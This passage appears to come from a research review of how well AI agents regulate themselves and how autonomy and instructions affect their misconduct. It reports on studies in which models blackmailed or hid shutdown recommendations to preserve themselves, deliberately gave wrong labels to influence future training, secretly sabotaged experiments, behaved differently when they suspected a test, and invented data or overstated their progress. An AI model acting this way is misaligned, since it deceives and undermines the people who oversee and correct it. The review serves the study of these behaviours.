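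Lowering every estimate would correct the average, but an agent that gave every repair a 35% chance of success still couldn't tell which ones to abandon. The researchers also measured how often a successful repair received a higher estimate than a failed one. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored 53% to 64% before starting work and 51% to 58% after seeing the finished repair. With only 100 tasks, the difference between the before and after scores could be due to chance.

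Doubts during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much in the runs that succeeded. Stopping whenever confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failed ones.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern on 499 easier repairs. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. This may be because the agents were judging their own unfinished work, while the assessors in the other study read a record of another agent's work and were told to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation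 is only a guess. Reasoning models were no better than the others at this, so the training that helps models correct planted errors doesn't seem to help them predict their own failures.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a 2026 paper, argues that an agent's estimate at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because several next steps may be reasonable. It also warns that a score pooled over many tasks and steps reflects differences in difficulty as well as foresight. An agent can score well just by being less confident about tasks that look hard, without noticing anything about its own progress.

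Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could do about half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and roughly broke even. Every model's choices were close to rational given its own estimates, so the poor decisions came from poor estimates, which is a weakness in monitoring.

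### Adjusting effort and spending

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell when a task would exceed its budget. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse. The researchers first let each agent work without a limit. They then replayed the run up to each step and asked the same model to estimate how much more it would use or declare the task impossible.

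In runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their estimates dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, ending each run when the model first rated the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

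These savings come from applying a stopping rule to recorded runs. They show that a model's answers can help software decide when to stop, but not that the model would stop by itself. The original agents also had no budget to keep to, so their spending is weak evidence of poor self-control.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested resource use more directly, by limiting how many searches and page visits a web agent could make. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't shown how many it had left, it averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. With a limit of 10, showing it the number left raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. With a limit of 100, the display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and question set.

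The agents can evidently adjust their effort when software does the counting. But the display came with advice on how to search at different budget levels, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Changing the plan

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in recordings of agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered on their own from 54.8% of the errors in the computer tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks, usually within two or three steps. On the computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

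When agents recovered from every error in a run, they completed the task 60.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovery probably helps, but easier tasks would also produce more recoveries and more successes. The researchers counted any retry mechanism built into the agent as self-recovery, so the rates don't measure what the models do by themselves.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), a controlled study, gives a better idea of how agents choose between trying again and trying something else. It tested open models on three kinds of tool error. After a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the same request. After an invalid value, it should correct the request, and if access is refused, it should stop and tell the user. This resembles the test of adaptation that Upreti and colleagues proposed.

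When a temporary error appeared in the tool's output, where errors normally appear, five of six models repeated the request in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in a note beside the user's request, the same five nearly always responded correctly to both temporary and correctable errors.

The position of a note could also keep a model from giving up when it should. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when it saw them in the usual form. It stopped after 2% when a note saying that retrying wouldn't help replaced the failed call, and after 100% when the same note appeared in a new message below the failed call. The layout of the conversation made the difference here, although an agent that repeats a hopeless request may look determined. The tests covered open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so larger commercial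 models may be less sensitive to layout.

On longer projects, agents sometimes stick with a failing plan because they misjudge its progress. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a research agent that reported its work was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. Agents in these tests tended to attribute poor results to their settings or too little training time, and rarely questioned the method. These are examples rather than measured rates.

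### Stopping and asking for help

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, such as a record that contradicts a file, and the agent should complete one and stop or ask about the other. An agent that never did anything would get full marks on a test that only rewarded stopping. Here it scores zero, as does an agent that always acts, because passing requires handling both tasks in a pair correctly.

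The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. Success on the ordinary tasks only weakly predicted success at stopping. Some agents noticed the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first, find no suitable seat, and then report that it couldn't rebook, leaving the user without a flight.

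In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for help when they need it. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 database and software tasks. Agents could get a missing detail by asking a simulated colleague a specific question, but they often had to start work before they could see that anything was missing. A model passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded.

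| Model | Passed with full information (database / software) | Passed when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% |

The pass rates make some models look worse at asking than they are, because a model fails a task if it leaves even one detail unresolved. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four details, it will ask about all four in 14% of attempts, and will do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That 36% is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks, so the last column is the fairer measure. Even by that measure, every model missed many of the details.

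The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. In those cases it was monitoring its progress but not acting on what it found.

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each useful question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and earned a final reward based on the share of missing details it had found. After training, it asked better questions and passed more held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This is direct evidence that training can produce an important part of self-regulation without changing how autonomous the agent is.

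### What the scaffold contributes

Woo and colleagues also built a recovery layer into the software that runs the model. Although this sits outside the agent program, it does a scaffold's job by changing what the model reads. When a request fails because of a temporary fault:

1. The layer detects the error and classifies it as temporary.
2. It adds a message repeating the error and advising that the same request should work if retried.
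3. The model sends the request again and continues with the task.

In ToolMaze, a public set of tests in which tools are made to fail, Qwen3-8B passed 43% of the tasks with temporary faults when the layer was on and 3% when it was off. Nearly all of the apparent self-regulation therefore came from the layer, although someone who saw only the agent's actions might think that the model had diagnosed the fault and decided to try again.

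Removing the layer had a smaller effect in a test with a coding agent. When a service refused access to data, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the layer on. With the layer off, it still reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. In the other runs, it wrote a results file with invented data. The models could therefore regulate themselves to some extent without the layer, although the test had only six tasks per model.

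A second model can also check an agent's work. Tsui's results suggest this should help, because models correct errors more readily when someone else appears to have made them. But the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study gave 72% of the failed repairs at least a 70% chance of being correct, so a checker with that cutoff would have accepted most of the failures. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of failed repairs rated this highly to 45%.

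In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), the scaffold counts consecutive failures and contacts a person when the count exceeds a limit, so the model doesn't have to recognise that it is stuck. The paper calls this limit the agent's "degree of autonomy". With a limit of three, the fourth consecutive failure triggers a request.

| What the agent appears to do | What monitors the work | What decides what to do |
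|---|---|---|
| Retries after a temporary fault | Recovery layer | The layer gives advice, and the model acts on it |
| Adjusts its searching to its budget | Scaffold counts the searches | Model, with advice from the scaffold |
| Ends a hopeless run early | Model judges whether the task is possible | Stopping rule in the scaffold |
| Asks an expert after repeated failures | Scaffold counts the failures | Scaffold |
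| Asks about a missing requirement | Model | Model |

Only the last row describes self-regulation by the model alone. The others are still useful, and a user may not care whether the model or the software around it corrects errors. But a model that seems to regulate itself in one product may not do so in another that lacks the same software.

### The effect of autonomy on self-regulation

None of these studies varied how closely a person supervised an agent and measured self-regulation as the outcome. Changing the failure limit in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* would change how often the agent asks for help, but only because the scaffold would contact a person after fewer or more failures.

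The nearest comparison is in HiL-Bench, where agents attempted the same tasks with and without a colleague to ask. On the database tasks, more of Gemini's failures involved unfinished work and fewer involved mistakes in the work when it had no one to ask. The GPT models failed in much the same way in both conditions. This suggests that the effect of having someone to ask depends on the model. The evidence is indirect, though, because an agent with no one to ask can't show whether it would have asked.

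A better experiment would let the agent ask questions in every condition and vary only whether a person has to approve its actions. For example, the overnight agent could convert 200 files, overwriting the originals. In 100 of them, the agent would have no way to tell whether the dates were day-first or month-first. It could always skip a file and leave a question for the morning. The experimenter would randomly assign each run to require approval for every overwrite or for none, and would tell the agent whether approval was required. The retry rules and limits would be the same in every run, and no second model would check the work.

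The test would mainly measure whether the agent questions an ambiguous file before first trying to overwrite it. Suppose it does so for 60 of the 100 ambiguous files when a person approves each overwrite. If the number rises to 75 without approvals, autonomy has made the agent more careful. If it falls to 40, the agent was more careful when it expected someone to look at its work. The number of clear files it questions should stay about the same, since otherwise the agent may only have become more or less hesitant about everything.

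The first file in each run would show the effect of what the agent had read about its freedom, because nobody would have approved or refused anything yet. Later files would also show the effect of working with or without approvals. Repeating the experiment with a model before and after training it to ask better questions would show whether that training still works when nobody has to approve the agent's actions.

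## Experiments that change how independently an agent is told to act

A company can change how its overnight agent behaves by telling it to solve problems by itself or to leave anything doubtful for a person, even if the model, tools and approval settings stay the same. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, varied instructions like these across more than 600,000 runs. They recorded how often the agents did something their users would disapprove of. Their experiment bears more directly on autonomy than tests in which every agent had the same instructions, but it changed only what the agents read about their independence, while their actual freedom stayed the same.

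### Earlier demonstrations and their critics

The experiment followed a dispute about *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which placed 16 models in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. Some models used blackmail or leaked confidential information when the company's plans threatened their goals or their continued operation. In one test, the blackmail rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for GPT-4.1.

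The researchers also varied the circumstances and found that either a conflict over goals or a threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful actions in some models. The blackmail stopped when they removed both. The agents could send email without approval in every version, so that freedom alone wasn't enough to produce blackmail. Whether it contributed is unclear, because no version required approval. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the models as acting to "achieve their assigned goals or preserve their autonomy". Here, "autonomy" means something the models stood to lose rather than the lack of supervision they all worked under.

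*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the UK AISI team, accepts one conclusion that people drew from the study, that current safety training sometimes fails badly, for whatever reason. It argues that the study provides no evidence for another, that the training fails because models reason about consequences in the way that instrumental convergence predicts. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the study, likewise described the study's aim as an "existence proof".

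*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human traits into the animals' behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar mistakes in the AI research, which often lacked clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

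A control condition can still mislead if researchers add it too late. Suppose they write 20 versions of a scenario in which an agent faces replacement, and the agent misbehaves 5% of the time in each. If they run each version 20 times, there is a 79% chance that the agent will misbehave in at least three runs (15%) of at least one version. They pick that version, remove the threat and run it again. The rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. Fresh runs of both versions would remove the effect of luck, but the version with the threat would still have an advantage because the wording was tuned with the threat in place.

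Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem because their first scenarios usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour. They revised some scenarios around a dozen times before it appeared. To keep the comparisons fair, they tried the revisions on randomly chosen models and random combinations of circumstances, instead of the combination most likely to produce misconduct. Two of the critics helped, Summerfield by discussing the project with the team and Luettgau by advising on the statistics. Because the researchers still adjusted the scenarios to provoke misconduct, the overall rates are poor estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

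### Twelve changes in eleven settings

The team registered its research questions and planned analysis in advance. It tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 11 environments and collected 628,653 samples. The models did office jobs such as drafting emails, sorting a chief executive's messages, filtering spam and reviewing security alerts. Each environment offered an opportunity for one kind of unsanctioned behaviour, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. GPT-5 used a written description of the behaviour to judge whether it had occurred.

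A program set 12 factors randomly and independently of one another for each run. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter if agents reason as instrumental convergence predicts. These included whether the agent had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether the agent faced replacement, and whether someone would check its actions. The "non-strategic" factors included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and several kinds of instruction, including the one about independence, which had five versions.

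| Version | What the agent reads | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong independence | Solve problems alone and act without "human handholding" | 40% |
| Encouraged independence | Act independently when doing the work | 30% |
| Neutral | Neither encouragement nor discouragement | 20% |
| Encouraged consultation | Lean towards consulting people when uncertain | 5% |
| Required consultation | Leave difficult decisions to people | 5% |

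The researchers deliberately used uneven shares because they expected more misconduct from agents told to be independent and needed enough cases to study. They used the same shares when revising the scenarios, so 70% of their trial runs encouraged independence and only 10% encouraged or required consultation. A revision that increased misconduct only among agents told to be independent would therefore have looked successful. This could exaggerate the difference between the two groups, although the researchers don't think it is a major problem.

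### Measuring an effect in odds

The researchers summarised the results with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of unsanctioned behaviour:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors, and each c is how much a setting raises or lowers the rate. The formula uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Changing one factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the starting rate.

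If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, the odds are 1 to 9. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 9, which is 2 cases in 11, or about 18%. The same doubling raises a 1% rate to about 2% and a 50% rate to 67%. The researchers prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%.

The formula also assumes that the factors don't strengthen or weaken one another. If two factors each multiply the odds by 1.5, an agent that starts at 10% should reach 14% with one of them and 20% with both. An instruction to act independently might have little effect by itself but a large one when the agent also has a goal that conflicts with its user's, and the main analysis would miss this. The team tested a few combinations of factors and found no significant interactions, but none of the combinations included the independence instruction.

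### Independence compared with goals and threats

The independence instruction was among the four factors, out of 12, with the largest effects. The other three were goal instructions, goal conflict and explicit instructions to avoid misconduct. The independence instruction affected models at all levels of capability. The paper plots the size of its effect but does not give a number. UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, gives an increase of roughly 1.5 times for the two goal factors.

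| Factor | What changed | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Independence instruction | From required consultation to strong independence | Among the four largest, and fairly consistent in direction |
| Goal instruction | No stated goal, or a stated one | Odds about 1.5 times higher with a goal |
| Goal conflict | The agent's goal agrees or conflicts with people's | Odds about 1.5 times higher with a conflict, with some sign of a larger effect in more capable models |
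| Threat | None, a milder threat, or replacement | Smaller and less consistent |
| Human review | Someone will check the agent's actions, or no mention of this | Weak and inconsistent |
| Success of the action | The unsanctioned action would work, or would not | Small and inconsistent |

When the researchers analysed each model in each environment separately, the two goal factors increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. Threats also increased it on average, but less consistently, which is a reason to be careful with the earlier finding in *Agentic Misalignment* that a threat of replacement could be enough to cause blackmail.

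Some of the evidence about goals is also weaker than it looks. In one environment, a user asks the agent to send an email opposing an expensive purchase of computer chips, and the researchers count not sending it as unsanctioned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 weighed the request against the company's interests, listed its concerns for the user and asked whether to proceed. Many employers would call that good judgement, though the purchase was urgent and the user was busy.

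The same scoring causes a problem for the independence instruction, because an agent told to consult people will ask more questions, and asking counts against it in this environment. Consultation could therefore raise the measured rate of misconduct here while lowering it elsewhere. The team repeated its analysis without this environment and three others in which the agent's intentions were unclear. The effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, while most other effects hardly changed. The paper doesn't list the independence instruction among the exceptions, so that instruction's effect seems better supported than the effects of goals, at least for newer models.

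Differences between models were much larger than the effect of any instruction. GPT-5 never took the unsanctioned action in 5,309 runs across ten of the environments, even though in about 70% of those runs the instructions encouraged it to act independently. In the remaining environment, it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision 30% of the time, and the researchers think confusion explains some of these failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the unsanctioned action in every environment, at rates from 8% to 92%. All the models faced the same mix of instructions, so training is again the most likely reason for the difference.

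The weak effect of human review matters most for the question about autonomy. In this condition, an agent was told, for example, that its user would check the emails it had sent. If agents behave worse because nobody is supervising them, this message should have reduced unsanctioned behaviour. It had little consistent effect, whereas telling agents how independently to act clearly changed their behaviour. These results are more consistent with agents following instructions than with agents taking advantage of freedom.

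This doesn't rule out an effect of real supervision. A promise to check some emails later is much weaker supervision than requiring approval for each one before the agent sends it, and some models may not have noticed the message. The researchers also left the review factor out of the two environments in which the agent handled security alerts.

### Whether agents act for the consequences

An agent that acts strategically should be less likely to take an action that won't work. For example, an agent might leave an email unsent to keep news from a colleague, but this achieves nothing if the user is meeting that colleague the same afternoon. The researchers added details like this to some runs and found that they made only a small difference. They treat this as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent features of the story than to the results of their actions.

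The paper gives two caveats. Nobody checked whether the models understood that the action would fail. The clues were also subtle, such as a meeting in a calendar, whereas a goal conflict or threat might get several paragraphs of discussion. A model could therefore overlook a calendar entry even if consequences strongly affected its choices.

The researchers also measured how much of the variation in behaviour the six strategic factors explained together. They fitted the regression with the strategic factors alone, with the non-strategic factors alone, and with both, and recorded how much each version improved the predictions:

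Strategic share = (S − N + B) / 2B

S, N and B are the improvements from the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and both together. If they were 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share would be (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70% and didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. UK AISI calls the exact split somewhat arbitrary because it depends on which factors the team chose. A factor also counts as strategic because of what it changes in the situation, whether or not anyone observed the model reasoning strategically about it. For example, a goal conflict could increase misconduct just by drawing the model's attention to the opportunity.

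A later experiment stated the consequences openly and found a much larger effect. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed models 18 records of an AI refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, and asked them to label each record as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the prompts differed in how they said the labels would be used.

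| Stated consequence | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" labels will train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" labels will serve as the bad examples instead | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The records were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have changed the labels. The models' written reasoning sometimes included the same explanation, that an accurate label would teach future models to stop refusing. This behaviour is strategic, and it shows that consequences can strongly influence a model when they are obvious.

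The model read one prompt and returned one label, without the tools or long tasks that people associate with autonomous agents. Strategic behaviour therefore doesn't require much autonomy. Lynch and colleagues also tried a longer version, in which the model questioned another AI over many turns before labelling it. Under the first consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten long runs, compared with 62.2% of the short calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of the long runs, compared with 82.2% of the short calls. There were few long runs and the two models changed in opposite directions, so the results don't clearly show that more independent work made the behaviour more common.

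Models from other companies were much less affected. Under the first consequence, GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. Training probably explains part of this difference, but the comparison favours the other companies because the researchers chose records about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. The other companies' models might behave differently with records about matters they treat as important.

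### When an agent suspects a test

All these experiments used invented situations, and some models' written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues searched for these signs and found them most often in the Claude 4.5 family. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 30% of the records they searched. The rate ranged from 69% in one company email scenario to 2% in one where the agent sorted a chief executive's messages.

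An instruction's effect is harder to interpret when the agent may suspect it is being tested. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats at most doubled or halved the odds that the model suspected a test. Mentioning human review, or changing whether an action would work, affected suspicion about as much, although both had little effect on misconduct. A sentence meant to change only how closely someone supervises the agent can therefore also change whether the agent believes the situation is real. If the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, part of the apparent effect of supervision will come from suspicion.

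Several results suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the same features of a run could have made the scenario less convincing and blackmail less tempting. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment that provides better evidence. Researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

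The link between suspecting a test and behaviour may differ between models. Lynch and colleagues gave agents a research job that included an experiment the agent had objected to, and Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. There are too few runs to show a difference, but there is no sign that suspicion restrained it. A model that thinks it is in a story may also do what the story seems to call for.

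*From 8B to Frontier* reports an experiment that varied the instructions in a blackmail scenario. One version told the model that no human would review its actions. A Claude model refused in all 100 runs. It is hard to tell whether this good conduct depends on supervision, because the model also identified the scenario as a test. It had little reason to believe that nobody was watching, so the instruction may not have changed its view of the situation.

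A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort the scores in the other direction. In one run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the test, explained that it would not cover up misconduct, and refused to take part. The judge recorded unsanctioned behaviour because the model didn't report the invented security incident to anyone.

### Taking away feedback

An agent working alone may also no longer get reactions from other people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, studied what they call "toxic proactivity", in which agents break ethical rules to stay useful. They tested ten models in invented dilemmas from programming, cybersecurity, finance and healthcare. The agent chose from a menu of actions, and a second model described what happened next.

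They model the decision as a trade-off, in which the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λV

U is how well the action serves the task, V is 1 if the action crosses a safety limit and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the weight the agent gives to staying within the limit. If a harmful action has a U of 0.9 and an acceptable one has a U of 0.6, the agent chooses the harmful one whenever λ is below 0.3. Wang and colleagues distinguish two motives that could lead an agent to cross the limit: keeping itself running, and loyalty to a user whose wishes conflict with other people's safety.

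Most of the models misbehaved in more than 65% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in more than 98%. Without external feedback, the rate rose to 98.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' own ethical restraints are fragile without external enforcement. They also report that models with stronger reasoning relied less on deception and more on direct violations, which reached 80%.

The baseline for these rates is 50%, the rate expected from an agent choosing at random, because half of the actions on each menu were harmful. A program also rewrote each dilemma until the conflict was sharp enough, and the final scenarios had to score above 9 out of 10 in quality checks. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest published rate, also wrote the dilemmas and simulated the environment, so familiarity with its own style of story might have affected its choices.

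The change in feedback is more informative because it compares conditions, but changing feedback isn't the same as changing supervision. An agent uses feedback to learn that an action failed, caused damage or upset someone. Without it, the agent can't adjust its conduct to what happens, even if it is willing to. The overnight agent has no supervisor until morning but still gets feedback from error messages and the contents of its files. The result is stronger evidence that self-regulation depends on outside information than that agents behave badly when they don't need approval.

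An agent working alone may also be under pressure, such as from a deadline that nobody is available to extend. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models chose harmful tools more often under operational pressure. An experiment on autonomy would need to keep deadlines and workloads the same across conditions, or researchers could mistake an effect of pressure for an effect of autonomy.

### Following an instruction or acquiring a trait

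An agent that acts alone more often after reading that it should has followed an instruction, and UK AISI interprets the effect of the independence instruction this way. The instruction may also change what the agent is allowed to do. A user who tells an agent to solve problems without help has arguably approved some decisions that would otherwise need permission. Within each environment, however, the judges in *Propensity Inference* used the same description of unsanctioned behaviour whatever the agent had read.

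Obedience explains an agent's behaviour less fully when the agent does something the instruction plainly doesn't cover. For example, an instruction to work independently doesn't authorise an agent to hide a message that recommends shutting it down. If the instruction also makes the agent more likely to hide such a message, the agent may be interpreting it too broadly, or the instruction may weaken a restraint learned in training. Either could happen without the agent gaining a new goal.

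UK AISI describes the models as sensitive to whether an instruction encourages them to consult people when uncertain. Comparing each version of the instruction with the neutral one would show whether most of the difference comes from agents behaving better when told to consult or worse when told to be independent. In the first case, the experiment has mainly shown that written instructions can supply some self-regulation, while the second would give more reason to worry about encouraging independence.

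An experimenter could separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the freedom by varying both in the overnight case. Some agents would be told to work independently and others to consult people. Half of each group would need approval before changing the server's schedule, and the experimenter would record what each agent first tried to do. Suppose agents told to consult try to postpone the shutdown in 4% of runs and those told to be independent in 8%, with or without the approval rule. The instruction would then explain the whole difference. If the rate rose to 15% only for agents that were told to be independent and needed no approval, freedom would be adding to the effect of the instruction.

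A trait should also outlast the instruction that encouraged it. The experimenter could replace "work independently" with neutral wording halfway through the night and see whether the agent still acted alone. If it did, it might only be continuing the pattern in its recent history, as some models did when Menon and colleagues changed the models' investment goal after 15 steps. A new run without that history would rule out this explanation, but a model with fixed parameters would carry nothing over from the earlier run.

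Researchers could test for a lasting change by training one copy of a model on records of tasks it had completed alone, and another on records of similar tasks completed with a person approving each step. They would match the records for difficulty and success, then test both copies with the same neutral instruction and approval rules. If the first copy asked for help less often or persisted longer on new tasks, training on its experience of working independently would have produced a trait.

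## Agents given no task or made to earn their survival

An agent working on records overnight may finish at midnight, with hours left and no further instructions. The theories differ on whether it would start its own project and whether that project would reflect its training. Some researchers have tested this by running agents with no assigned task. Others have made agents spend simulated energy or real money to keep running, to see whether the need to survive changes what they do.

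### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run lasted ten cycles. In a cycle, the agent could write, keep notes in a permanent memory, and message a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start conversations. It couldn't browse the web or run code. When a cycle ended, the scaffold immediately started the next one, giving the agent its full history and a closing note it had written to itself.

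All 18 agents found something to do, and Szeider sorted the results into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Which models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a project | 7 | Every GPT-5 and o3 run, one Grok run | Designing an algorithm based on ant trails |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Two Sonnet runs, one Gemini, one Grok | Predicting its own next action |
| Reflecting on its own nature | 7 | Every Opus run, two Gemini, one Sonnet, one Grok | Asking whether it stays the same agent between cycles |

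One o3 agent started from the way ants mark good routes with pheromones and came up with a "negative pheromone" for marking bad ones. Over the following cycles it wrote out the algorithm, analysed a small case mathematically and wrote a simulation in Python. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it traced the code step by step and found four bugs. For most of the run, the agent kept to a goal nobody had assigned, and it checked its own work without being asked.

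A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. It opened its notes about itself instead, and then revised the experiment to predict only the type of action. It said the prediction had failed because it felt a strong pull to consult its notes. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour. When Szeider asked the models to rate all the agents' histories for signs of experience, from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human), the same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

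GPT-5, o3 and Opus each followed a single pattern in all three runs. If the 18 labels had fallen at random, any one model would have had about a 9% chance of three matching runs, so luck is unlikely to explain three such models out of six. All the agents had the same freedom and the same prompt, so the difference probably comes from training. However, Szeider set the models to produce output with little randomness, so repeated runs of one model would tend to look alike, although Grok, which had the lowest randomness setting, followed a different pattern each time. The three categories also came from looking at the runs, and some runs were hard to place, such as Grok's "project", a simulation of emotions with philosophical undertones.

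No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue beyond its session. This is weak evidence against the idea that freedom leads to self-preservation, since the agents could at least have asked the operator for more. But they had read that the scaffold would restart them after every cycle, and nothing in the prompt mentioned an end, so they had no shutdown to resist.

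### How much of a goal the prompt supplied

Szeider's prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." But it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. This amounts to an instruction to explore a topic of its choice, so an agent that did nothing for ten cycles would have been disobeying. The scaffold also used a template for reflecting and planning at the end of each cycle, which probably encouraged projects that lasted several cycles.

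The prompt described little besides cycles, memories and an operator, which made the agent itself an obvious topic. The operator's replies could also influence the choice of topic. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever it likes. The agent then chose "emergence" as its first subject. An Opus agent turned from philosophy towards scientific theories after the operator questioned a link it had drawn to Gödel's theorems in logic.

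Some models messaged the operator far more often than others, which gave the operator more chances to influence them. Sonnet sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and Opus 7.7, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3. The model that always reflected on itself had much more contact with the operator than the models that always built projects. The operator may have encouraged the reflection, or reflective agents may have had more to ask.

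The prompt can explain why every agent did something, but not why GPT-5 and Opus did such different things. Szeider attributes the patterns to training rather than real self-awareness. It remains unclear whether an agent would start a project without being told to explore, because none of the 18 had permission to do nothing.

### Agents that write their own tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) tested an agent that was explicitly instructed to find a goal. The scaffold required a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write a task for itself before each run and then solve it. The agent could run code and read, write and list files, and it kept a memory file between runs. The system prompt also encouraged it to be curious.

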